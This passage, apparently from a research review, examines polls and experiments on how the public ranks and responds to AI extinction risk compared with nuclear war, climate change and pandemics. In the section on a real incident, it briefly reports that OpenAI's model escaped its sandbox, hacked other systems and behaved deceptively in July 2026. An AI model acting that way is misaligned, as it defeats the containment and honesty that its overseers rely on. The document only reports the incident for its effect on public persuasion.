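*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, run from 6 to 14 June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT launched. Zhang and Dafoe showed each person five risks, chosen at random from 15 global risks in a World Economic Forum report. They defined a global risk as something that could significantly harm at least one in ten people worldwide. Respondents estimated the chance that each risk would happen within ten years, then rated how badly it would affect several countries or industries, from "minimal" to "catastrophic".

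The AI item, which 573 people saw, covered any intended or unintended consequences of AI that caused "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment". The figures below for seven of the 15 risks come from adding up the answers in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

| Risk | Put the chance at 60% or more | Expected severe or catastrophic impact |
|---|---|---|
| Major natural disasters | 63% | 64% |
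| Large-scale cyber attacks | 62% | 61% |
| Failure to address climate change | 45% | 43% |
| Rapid spread of infectious diseases | 35% | 53% |
| Use of weapons of mass destruction | 33% | 69% |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 28% | 35% |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 26% | 37% |

Fewer people expected a severe or catastrophic impact from AI than from any of the other 14 risks. On average, though, they rated its impact about as high as that of failing to address climate change, because 13% said the impact of that failure would be minimal. More people said they didn't know how large the impact would be for AI (15%) than for weapons of mass destruction (10%).

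The ten-year limit may have lowered AI's ranking. Later in the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. Twelve percent of respondents thought the result would be extremely bad, possibly human extinction, and about 21% more thought it would be bad on balance. These people may have expected the harm to come after 2028, but the median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by then. The time limit therefore explains the ranking only if people expected a delay between the machines and the harm.

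People's doubts about likelihood may also have affected their impact ratings. In another part of the survey, respondents thought it less important to manage AI failures that could kill at least a tenth of humanity than to manage AI that might act against its users' values, for instance by physically harming them. That makes little sense unless they discounted the first danger as improbable. If they did the same with the 15 global risks, AI's low impact score partly reflects its low likelihood score.

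### Polls on human extinction

From 7 to 11 April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 adult US citizens how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction. AI ranked fifth, with 46% at least somewhat concerned about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race ...". Nuclear weapons and world war tied for first at 66%, followed by a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). Below AI were an act of God (42%), an asteroid impact (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%).

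The order was different when YouGov asked how likely each cause was to wipe out humanity. An act of God rose to third, with 62% calling it at least somewhat likely, compared with 44% for AI. Some believers presumably think that God will end the world and see no reason for concern, while less devout respondents may be resigned to it.

Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults online later in April and asked them to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and climate change came second. A pandemic, with 8%, and an asteroid impact also ranked ahead of AI, which got 4%.

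From 7 to 18 September 2023, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked 3,242 American adults which of five hazards was the most concerning threat to humanity. *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad*, by El Baz and Park, reports that 37% chose nuclear war, 30% climate change, 16% a deadly pandemic and 14% AI, with an asteroid strike last.

In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years", without giving them a list to choose from. The survey ran from 31 July to 2 August 2024. The researchers used a language model to sort the answers into categories and checked the sorting by hand. They estimated that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25%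 asteroids or other cosmic events, and about 9% AI, roughly as many as would name natural disasters. They compared these results with a 2023 poll in which British people had picked up to three causes from a list.

| Poll | What people did | Nuclear | Climate | Pandemic | AI | Nuclear divided by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Rated their concern about each | 66% | 52% | 53% | 46% | 1.4 |
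| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Chose the likeliest | 42% | Second place | 8% | 4% | 10.5 |
| El Baz and Park, US, September 2023 | Chose the most concerning | 37% | 30% | 16% | 14% | 2.6 |
| British list poll cited by Elsey and Moss, 2023 | Chose up to three | 55% | 38% | 29% | 17% | 3.2 |
| Elsey and Moss, Britain, July–August 2024 | Named three without a list | 42% | 58% | 37% | 9% | 4.7 |

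Nuclear weapons rank ahead of AI in every row, whatever the method, but the size of their lead depends on the method. A campaigner and an opponent could both cite these polls accurately, since nearly half of Americans fear extinction from AI but hardly any consider it the main danger.

### How the question makes the ranking

Suppose ten people each rate their concern about nuclear war at 8 out of 10 and their concern about AI at 7. If a pollster instead asks them to choose the one that concerns them most, all ten choose nuclear war and AI gets 0%, even though the ratings are nearly equal. A single choice measures only how many people put a hazard first, not how concerned they are about the others. This probably explains much of the difference between YouGov's 46% and Rethink Priorities' 4%.

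AI got 4% in the April poll and 14% in the September poll, although people chose one of the same five hazards both times. In April they chose the most likely cause of extinction, and in September the most concerning threat to humanity, which someone could take to include lost jobs or mass surveillance. The samples also came from different online panels, and the CAIS statement appeared between the two polls. Any of these differences could have raised AI's share, and the figures alone don't show which did.

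Rankings based on how "concerned" people are about each threat are hard to interpret. Rethink Priorities points out that someone who says she is concerned about extinction from AI might mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that she is anxious about it. When its pollsters asked separately how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, 72% said only a little or not at all. Almost everyone would agree that extinction is terrible, so less likely hazards may rank higher when people are asked about concern than when they are asked about probability.

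Answers also depend on the period a poll asks about. In a YouGov poll that set no deadline, 44% of respondents called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years and only 9% within ten. The answer options weren't identical, but a difference this large suggests that many people see AI as a later danger. A nuclear war could start tomorrow, so asking about a short period tends to move nuclear weapons up the ranking.

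A list reminds people of hazards they might not have thought of. AI got 17% in the British poll, which gave people a list, and 9% in Elsey and Moss's survey, which did not. That fall is more striking because climate change rose from 38% to 58%. Elsey and Moss explain that almost everyone in their survey named three causes, while people who chose from the list picked about two on average, which should have made every share higher in their survey. They suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. A list removes that embarrassment because the pollster has already treated AI as a reasonable answer.

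The share of people naming nuclear weapons also fell without the list, from 55% to 42%, because many people wrote "war", which Elsey and Moss counted separately. When they combined the two categories, 75% had named war or weapons of mass destruction, more than the 65% who had named climate change or another environmental problem. Climate change therefore ranks first in their survey if nuclear weapons are counted on their own, but environmental problems rank second if all wars are counted together.

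Uneven descriptions cause a similar problem. RAND's *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers "harms from artificial intelligence" alongside "severe pandemics" and nuclear war. The AI item includes harms as minor as a faked photograph, while the pandemic item excludes a mild flu season. Someone who took the wording literally would have good reason to rate AI harms as more likely than a severe pandemic but less serious.

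Concern about AI stayed at 46% when YouGov changed the other questions in its poll. Earlier in April 2023, YouGov had asked 20,810 American adults its question about AI just after asking them about machines overtaking human intelligence and about an open letter that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics reasonably suspected that these questions had frightened people. YouGov then removed the question about machine intelligence, moved the one about the letter later in the poll, and added the eight other causes of extinction.

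### More concern about the parts than the whole

In the April poll, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race before naming any possible causes. Only 43% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 66% when asked about nuclear weapons causing it. So at least 23% of the sample were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, though they had not expressed concern about humanity ending when asked a few questions earlier.

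YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. For example, humanity can't be more likely to end in a nuclear war than to end from any cause. But the poll measured concern, not probability, and people may have become more concerned as they went through the questions. For AI, the difference between 46% and 43% is within the poll's margin of error of about 3 points, so the evidence for the effect comes mostly from the questions about nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

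A comparison between surveys supports the same conclusion. Elsey and Moss cite a median estimate among Americans of about 15% for the chance of extinction from AI alone by 2100. Members of the public surveyed by Karger's team put the chance of extinction from any cause at 5%. The samples differed, but that is unlikely to explain why the estimate for one cause was three times the estimate for all causes together.

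If naming a cause makes people more concerned about extinction, listing a hazard in a poll raises its figure. The effect is probably largest for unfamiliar hazards, because people think of nuclear war without prompting. The 46% for AI may therefore be accurate for people who have just heard about the danger, but too high for the same people on an ordinary day. This is a guess, though it fits AI's higher result in the British poll that gave respondents a list.

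### Who puts AI higher

Republicans and Democrats rank AI very differently, which national figures don't show. In the Chicago Council's survey, 22% of Republicans chose AI as the most concerning threat and 9% chose climate change. Among Democrats, 7% chose AI and 50% chose climate change. Rethink Priorities found a similar but weaker pattern, with 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats choosing AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

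This doesn't show that Republicans are more worried about AI, because someone who dismisses climate change still has to choose another hazard. Half of Republicans chose nuclear war, and others chose AI. Elsey and Moss suspected the same of voters for Reform, a right-wing British party. Reform voters were the most likely to name AI, though their party hadn't mentioned it in its manifesto, and they were much less likely to name climate change. Asking people to rate each hazard separately would avoid this problem.

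Age makes a difference even when people rate each threat separately. In YouGov's April poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Concern about nuclear weapons didn't vary with age, so nearly as many adults under 30 were concerned about AI as about nuclear weapons, but among those 65 and over, less than half as many were.

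Part of the age difference comes from general pessimism. Thirty percent of the younger group thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% of the older group. Research on apocalyptic belief found in 2026 that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime rate all global risks as more severe (UCI School of Social Ecology, *Apocalypse now*). The influence could also run the other way, since people who see grave dangers everywhere might well conclude that the end is near.

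A high rating for AI may reflect a respondent's general pessimism more than their view of AI. In the YouGov poll, 10% of people were concerned about all nine causes of extinction, including alien invasion, and 17% were concerned about none. These 27% don't affect the ranking because they add the same amount to every hazard's total, so the order depends entirely on the other 73%, who were concerned about some causes but not others. Making respondents choose a single hazard also removes the effect of general pessimism, but it hides close seconds.

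### The public and the experts

The public can rank AI lower among threats than specialists do and still think it more likely to cause extinction. Americans' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 is five times that of the tournament's AI specialists and about forty times that of its superforecasters. But those specialists and superforecasters thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, while ten times as many Americans chose nuclear war as chose AI. The last two ratios can't be compared, because one is of probabilities and the other of vote shares, but they show that the public and the forecasters rank the two threats in opposite order.

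The public also appears to overestimate other dangers. Zhang and Dafoe calculated that their respondents' average answers implied about eight of the 15 global risks happening within ten years, each bad enough to harm a tenth of the world's population. They thought people might have drifted towards the middle of the scale, labelled 40–60%, and warned against taking the percentages literally. The ranking of the risks is more trustworthy than the percentages, and it largely matched that of nearly 1,000 experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum. Both groups considered extreme weather, natural disasters and cyber attacks the most likely risks, and weapons of mass destruction the most damaging. The public rated climate change lower than the experts did.

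The public and the forecasters may also have different disasters in mind. The tournament's superforecasters rated AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, but less likely to kill a tenth of humanity. People who don't see extinction as uniquely bad could easily treat the two questions as one. If members of the public hear "extinction" and picture an enormous number of deaths, their ranking of nuclear war above AI agrees with the superforecasters' ranking for the death of a tenth of humanity, and would be a reasonable answer to the question as they understood it.

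A 2023 paper on perceptions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, combined forecasters' estimates with opinion data. It concluded that people see a greater risk of catastrophe or extinction from AGI than from other existential threats, which seems to contradict the polls. It also reported that this perceived risk had risen faster over the previous year than that from nuclear war or climate change, and that experts and non-experts agreed that AGI was a pressing danger.

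The forecasters probably explain most of the contradiction, since the tournament's participants also ranked AI first as an extinction risk. The word "AGI" also directs attention to the most capable systems, while pollsters usually ask about "AI", which could mean a chatbot. The rapid rise is compatible with a low rank, since a hazard can double from 5% to 10% and still be last. Experts and the public can also agree that AI is a pressing danger without agreeing that it is the most pressing one. The paper's claim is plausible for forecasters thinking about extinction, but the public polls from 2023 and 2024 don't support it.

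Whether experts or the public worry more about AI can depend on which experts a researcher asks and which of AI's effects the study covers. The German study of 71 AI scenarios by Brauner and his colleagues found the public more worried than academic experts, because it covered AI's effects in general and its experts were not mainly people who study extinction.

### Fear of AI in 2026

Chapman University has surveyed Americans' fears since 2014. It conducted the 2026 survey in spring, before the July attack on Hugging Face. "AI harming the political process" ranked third among all fears listed, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reported that Americans fear AI more than climate change.

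The survey had at least five items about AI. Fear of AI replacing people at work and fear of AI harming personal relationships both ranked just below climate change. Fear of AI hurting the environment ranked just behind high medical bills, which were 18th. Each additional item meant that another AI-related fear could reach the top ten. A single item on "harm from AI" might have ranked anywhere among them, or higher than all of them.

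None of the five is about extinction. Someone who fears that fake videos will decide an election may still find it absurd that AI could kill everyone. The survey's most common fear, as in most years, was corrupt government officials, which ranked above another world war. Few people can believe that corrupt officials are more likely than a world war to end civilisation, so respondents must have been reporting what troubles them in life. The result is not directly comparable with any of the extinction polls, and it doesn't show that people now see AI as a greater threat to humanity than climate change.

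The exact ranks are also uncertain. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports that 51.9% of respondents feared AI harming politics, 51.8% feared a loved one falling seriously ill, and 49.7% feared AI harming the economy. The survey sampled just over 1,200 people and had a margin of error of 3.79 percentage points, and the magazine calls the order of the third to tenth fears a toss-up.

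AI rose to third place partly because other fears fell. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) lists government tracking of personal data as the tenth most common fear in 2025, at 52.7%. AI ranked third in 2026 with 51.9%, which would have missed the top ten a year earlier. Fear of corrupt officials also fell, from 69.1% to 61.1%.

Popular Science writes that 2026 was the first year the survey included AI, but Chapman University's 2025 list already had an item on AI replacing people in the workforce. That year, before the survey asked about elections, more respondents feared this (49.2%) than feared climate change affecting the place where they live (41.5%).

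Marketplace also reports that people who used AI a lot feared it less. YouGov found the opposite in April 2023, when 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two surveys asked about different harms, and the users had probably changed too. Frequent users just over four months after ChatGPT's launch were likely to be enthusiasts who followed the debate about AI's dangers, but by 2026 they included many people who only wanted help with everyday tasks such as email.

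Chapman asked people how afraid they were, not what they wanted governments to do. Someone can fear a loved one's illness without expecting Congress to act on it, or want Congress to prepare for an asteroid without being afraid of one. The list of fears is therefore not necessarily "a priority list" for anyone who wants to improve the world, as Marketplace's correspondent suggested.

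## Experiments on messages about AI catastrophe

Polls record what people think about AI, but they can't show whether warnings caused those views. If people who have read about AI and extinction worry more than people who haven't, the reading may have worried them, or they may have read about it because they were already worried. Questioning the same people before and after a warning only partly solves this problem, especially if they chose to hear it, as the audience did in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*.

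Researchers can isolate the effect of a warning by choosing at random who receives it. If a computer randomly splits 2,000 people into two groups, the groups will be nearly alike in age, politics and existing worry about AI, as well as in traits nobody thought to measure. Both groups are also exposed to the same news that week. If one group then reads a warning and gives clearly higher ratings than the other, the warning is almost certainly the cause. But if the other group reads nothing, the difference includes the effect of thinking about AI at all, and any article on the subject might have produced some of it.

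### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of AI catastrophe lowers concern about the harms AI does now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* in 2016 about a "blind spot" in AI research, and people have worried since at least then that misguided fears could misdirect money and effort. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender were blunter in *Scientific American* in 2023: "AI causes real harm. Let's focus on that over the end-of-humanity hype." Such critics add that the catastrophe story suits technology companies because it is about what their products might do one day. The *Nature* editorial that Huw Price attacked is another example of this criticism.

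The hypothesis is the "worry budget" theory applied to the risks of a single technology. The rival theory, that concern spreads, can be applied the same way. Someone who has just read that AI could end humanity might think worse of AI in general, including the software that screens job applications.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the hypothesis with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't change them to fit the results.

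The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening texts in the style of *The New York Times*, so that no set would work better just because its original writing was livelier. This makes the comparison between groups cleaner but the reading less realistic, because people usually see these warnings with a famous name or a photograph attached and can scroll past them.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study. The main questions were how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

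The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's answers. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so even if the headlines had no effect, three or four p-values would probably have fallen below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted p-values account for the number of tests.

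| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
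| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The average would rise by that much if one reader in four moved up one point and the rest didn't change their ratings. On the ten-point scale, the rise was only 0.31 points, while a proportional increase would have been more than half a point. The effect is probably real, since it appeared in two separate samples, but it is small and depends somewhat on the scale.

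The capability question is also ambiguous. It asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, so someone who believes that AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't has no good way to answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed after Study 1 that the question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they added separate questions about each. For catastrophe, however, the regression results in their article cover only the capability question. Those results are better evidence that the headlines made people think AI could cause a catastrophe than that the headlines made people expect one.

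The results for present harms are mixed. In Study 1, reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms, whereas distraction would have lowered those ratings. The rise was about two-thirds as large as the rise in ratings for catastrophe. This fits the theory that concern about one AI risk spreads to others, but the control group had read nothing, so any alarming text about AI might have had the same effect. In Study 3, the rise was smaller and was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment.

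The best evidence for distraction comes from Study 2, where the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points out of ten. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the conventional limit of 0.05, but the evidence is almost as strong as it would be at 0.049, so the result shouldn't be dismissed. But people in the same study who had read about existential risk also rated present harms as 0.36 points more likely. The evidence for that increase is much weaker, but if risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, the two changes at least partly cancel out.

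Study 3 did not replicate the fall in perceived impact, finding instead a rise of 0.11 points. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, at least among Americans. Study 3 also measured concern more reliably, because its participants rated every statement about present harms, while each participant in Study 2 rated one statement picked at random. Half of Study 2's participants were British, so a distraction effect confined to Britain would fit both results, but there is no obvious reason to expect one.

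In Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and thought those harms were more likely. They rated the two about equally for impact, even though the end of humanity would be far worse than biased decisions and misinformation. Respondents may have given catastrophe a lower impact rating because they found it hard to believe in, as Zhang and Dafoe's respondents seem to have done in 2018, or they may have taken "significant" to mean something like "relevant to my life".

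The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones. The evidence supports this more careful claim better than it supports the "do not distract" in the paper's title.

Hanna, Bender and the others could also reply that the experiment missed their point. A newspaper has one front page and a legislature has a limited number of sitting days, so catastrophe could crowd out bias and misinformation in both places even if every reader and legislator cared equally about all three. Participants rating outcomes don't face that constraint, because they can rate them all highly. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the outcomes, which forces a choice, but their short article concentrates on the ratings. They provide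 strong evidence against the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract individuals, but little evidence on whether the warnings distract institutions, which is arguably more important.

Participants answered right after reading, and Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up survey, so the quarter-point difference might fade within a week. On the other hand, everyone in the study, including the control group, had already lived through a year of warnings since the CAIS statement. The experiment measured the effect of five more headlines, which could be much smaller than the total effect of the warnings.

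### Fear, hope and victims

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes an experiment on the tone of warnings, which she ran with 1,200 Americans for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly divided them into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one focused on promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

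The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, the fearful article raised the share of people who called existential risk from AI "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who called it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's. Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which limited its effect, so making an article more frightening may raise perceived risk less than the writer expects.

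Johanna then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support. The hopeful one raised it most, but the differences were too small to rule out chance, so the experiment doesn't show that a hopeful message works better than a frightening one. It suggests that frightening people further adds little support for regulation. Readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would be more effective, which fits the theory that people accept a frightening message when they believe they can cope with the threat.

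The results were different for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a pause, and readers who felt hopeful were less supportive. Perhaps readers who hear that researchers are making progress on safety see less need to stop. Campaigners who want a pause might therefore need a different article from those who want a regulator. Both the fearful and hopeful articles made people somewhat more likely to say they would read up on AI risks or talk about them within six months.

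Johanna warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had struggled to choose the right statistical methods. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, pointed out that she used only one article for each tone, so something other than the emotion could explain the differences. She also couldn't randomly assign people's feelings as she had the articles, so fear may have led people to support a pause, or an existing distrust of technology may have led to both.

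Describing an individual victim also seems to make a message more effective. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Concern rose after every story, but it rose significantly more after stories with an identifiable victim than after stories with statistics. The difference was explained by readers finding the stories about individuals more vivid. Some of the overall rise could come from asking people the same questions twice, but that would affect both kinds of story equally.

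A journalist can interview someone who lost a job because of biased software, but people who warn about extinction have no such victim to present, because none of the eight billion people it would kill has been harmed yet. The psychic numbing that Slovic described suggests that the enormous number of potential victims won't make up for the lack of an identifiable one.

Experts may be harder to persuade than the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* asked experts whether catastrophic risks were overstated, before and after they read short texts on AI safety. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to distinguish from chance. With only 111 experts spread over several texts, though, the study could have missed an effect as large as the one that Hoes and Gilardi found. The participants' favourite text was an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

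### Messages that people say would move them

A rise in perceived risk is useful to campaigners only if it leads people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

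The experiment used maximum difference scaling, which prevents participants from rating every message as important. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so the average participant saw every message three or four times. A message often picked as most compelling gets a high score, one often picked as least compelling gets a low score, and one picked equally often as each scores about zero.

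Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, helped by stronger results among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and were worst or second worst in most demographic groups. They did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, ranking fourth out of six.

Like the polls that made people choose a single cause of extinction, this test only ranks its options, so the messages about extinction may have had an effect even though they came last. The test had no control group that saw no messages, so it can't show whether any theme made people more willing to act.

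With only three messages per theme, a single weak one can also pull down the average. A message about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that the mental health theme would have scored about zero without it. Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme matters more than the wording, and the gap between the jobs and extinction themes does seem too wide for wording alone to explain.

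Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about loss of control, though both are about catastrophe, so a general reluctance to hear about mass death doesn't explain the difference. It may be that people know what a bomb does but find it much harder to picture an AI that escapes human control. Warnings about misuse may therefore work better than warnings about loss of control, though Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that the security news of the time raised the score for weapons of mass destruction.

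Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find rapid AI progress unrealistic, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The first explanation is the weakest. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, reminded its audience of death throughout, yet Trippenbach and colleagues count it as a success. They reply that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of their own cities. That is a fair reply, but it relies entirely on the third explanation. A general refusal to listen is also hard to reconcile with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Johanna, in which people who read about extinction did become more concerned about it.

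The authors, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, accept that AI could cause extinction and want the public to demand policies against it. Their finding is a little more credible because it goes against a message that many of their allies have relied on. But an earlier survey had already led them to favour messages about jobs and children, and they describe the test as validating that view.

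Extinction also ranked last in a British trial. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, the Social Change Lab ran a preregistered, randomised trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026 and measured their willingness to act on different AI harms after reading about them. On an index that ran up to 100, extinction scored 14, relationship harms 38, jobs 58 and environmental harms 100. These scores are not percentages of people willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which is better evidence than a stated intention, but that figure covers everyone in the trial, whatever they had read.

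The two tests gave similar results for messages about extinction but not for those about jobs, which ranked first in the United States and well behind messages about the environment in Britain. The American ranking might have been different if the test had included environmental messages. *Persuasion with precision*, research on British opinion by the consultancy Teneo, found that people worried more about safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control than about job losses. The issues that worry people evidently differ from those they will act on.

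People are also poor judges of what would move them. Someone who picks a message about children as the most compelling may be saying what they think a decent person should care about. Researchers can avoid this by showing different messages to people who don't know they are in a study and recording what they do. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes such a trial. Researchers working with Extinction Rebellion reached more than 350,000 Facebook users with adverts for local climate events, some using an urgent command and others a polite invitation. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, lists the risk that messages that work in an experiment might not mobilise anyone outside it.

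### A real incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave campaigners an example they had lacked. The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI at the time. It ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, and again on 13 and 20 August. These included dial tests, in which participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to show their moment-to-moment reactions.

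In the first round, the script used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's model had escaped its "sandbox", hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious says that the account had "a sizable persuasive effect", and that talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering.

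This fits the availability heuristic very well, since the incident gave people a real event to think of. They also brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. The script's description of AI risk as sounding like science fiction had encouraged this. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films make the danger seem unreal, but in these groups the films seem to have helped, perhaps because people heard about a real case at the same time.

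However, this was not a randomised trial. Different people took part in each round, at least two weeks apart, and Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script, for example by replacing the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have made the second script more persuasive. People in a focus group also hear one another's reactions, so the reactions of eight horrified participants are not independent evidence. The firm gives no sample size or scores.

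Engagious doesn't name a client. It mainly found "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", which is most useful to people who want such guardrails. It also tested an optimistic script for the opposing side and concluded that the script's arguments were weak. Participants didn't believe the promises about health, food and the economy, or that AI would solve its own energy problem. But a firm looking for the best case for regulation may not have written the strongest opposing script. In Teneo's British research, one argument in favour of AI raised support from 45% to 56%, while the others tested had no measurable effect.

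The research is still useful for generating hypotheses, and this one would be easy to test properly. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a warning from Amodei, an account of the Hugging Face attack, both, or neither. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Johanna ran such a test or varied whether a warning compared AI with nuclear war or a pandemic. Their experiments therefore show how reading about catastrophe affects people, but not how adding the comparison changes that effect.

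### Why alarm may not lead to action

The gap exists partly because a message can clearly raise perceived risk while changing behaviour too little for an experiment to detect. Johanna's fearful article raised the share of people who called the risk "extremely high" by 7 percentage points. Suppose that one in ten people this alarmed would write to a politician, and that nobody else would. In an experiment with 300 people per group, the article would then leave 21 more people extremely alarmed and lead to about two extra letters, too few to distinguish from chance.

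People also need more than alarm to act. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, write that people may fail to act because a threat seems distant or irrelevant to them, or because they doubt their actions will make a difference. The researchers tested 17 ways of overcoming these obstacles on 7,624 people. Emphasising social relevance did most to motivate people to share news articles.

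All three obstacles apply to extinction from AI. Many people place it decades away, they have no experience of anything like it, and a single citizen can do very little about a model that a large company is developing. Job loss is more immediate and familiar, but the last obstacle can apply to it too. People in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI, but they rarely saw this as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain.

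Opposing a data centre avoids these problems, because the building is nearby and the council can refuse permission. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town with the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction. The petition collected more than 1,800 signatures, while the protest, in London, drew about 300 people. The comparison isn't quite fair, because signing a petition takes a minute and going to a protest takes most of a day, so PauseAI's 300 may have been more committed. But the residents also had a deadline and a decision they could influence, which warnings about superintelligence usually don't offer.

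Engagious found in its first round that participants backed six proposals, including government testing of AI systems and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but accepted specific measures. If these findings hold in larger samples, campaigners for these measures may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction.

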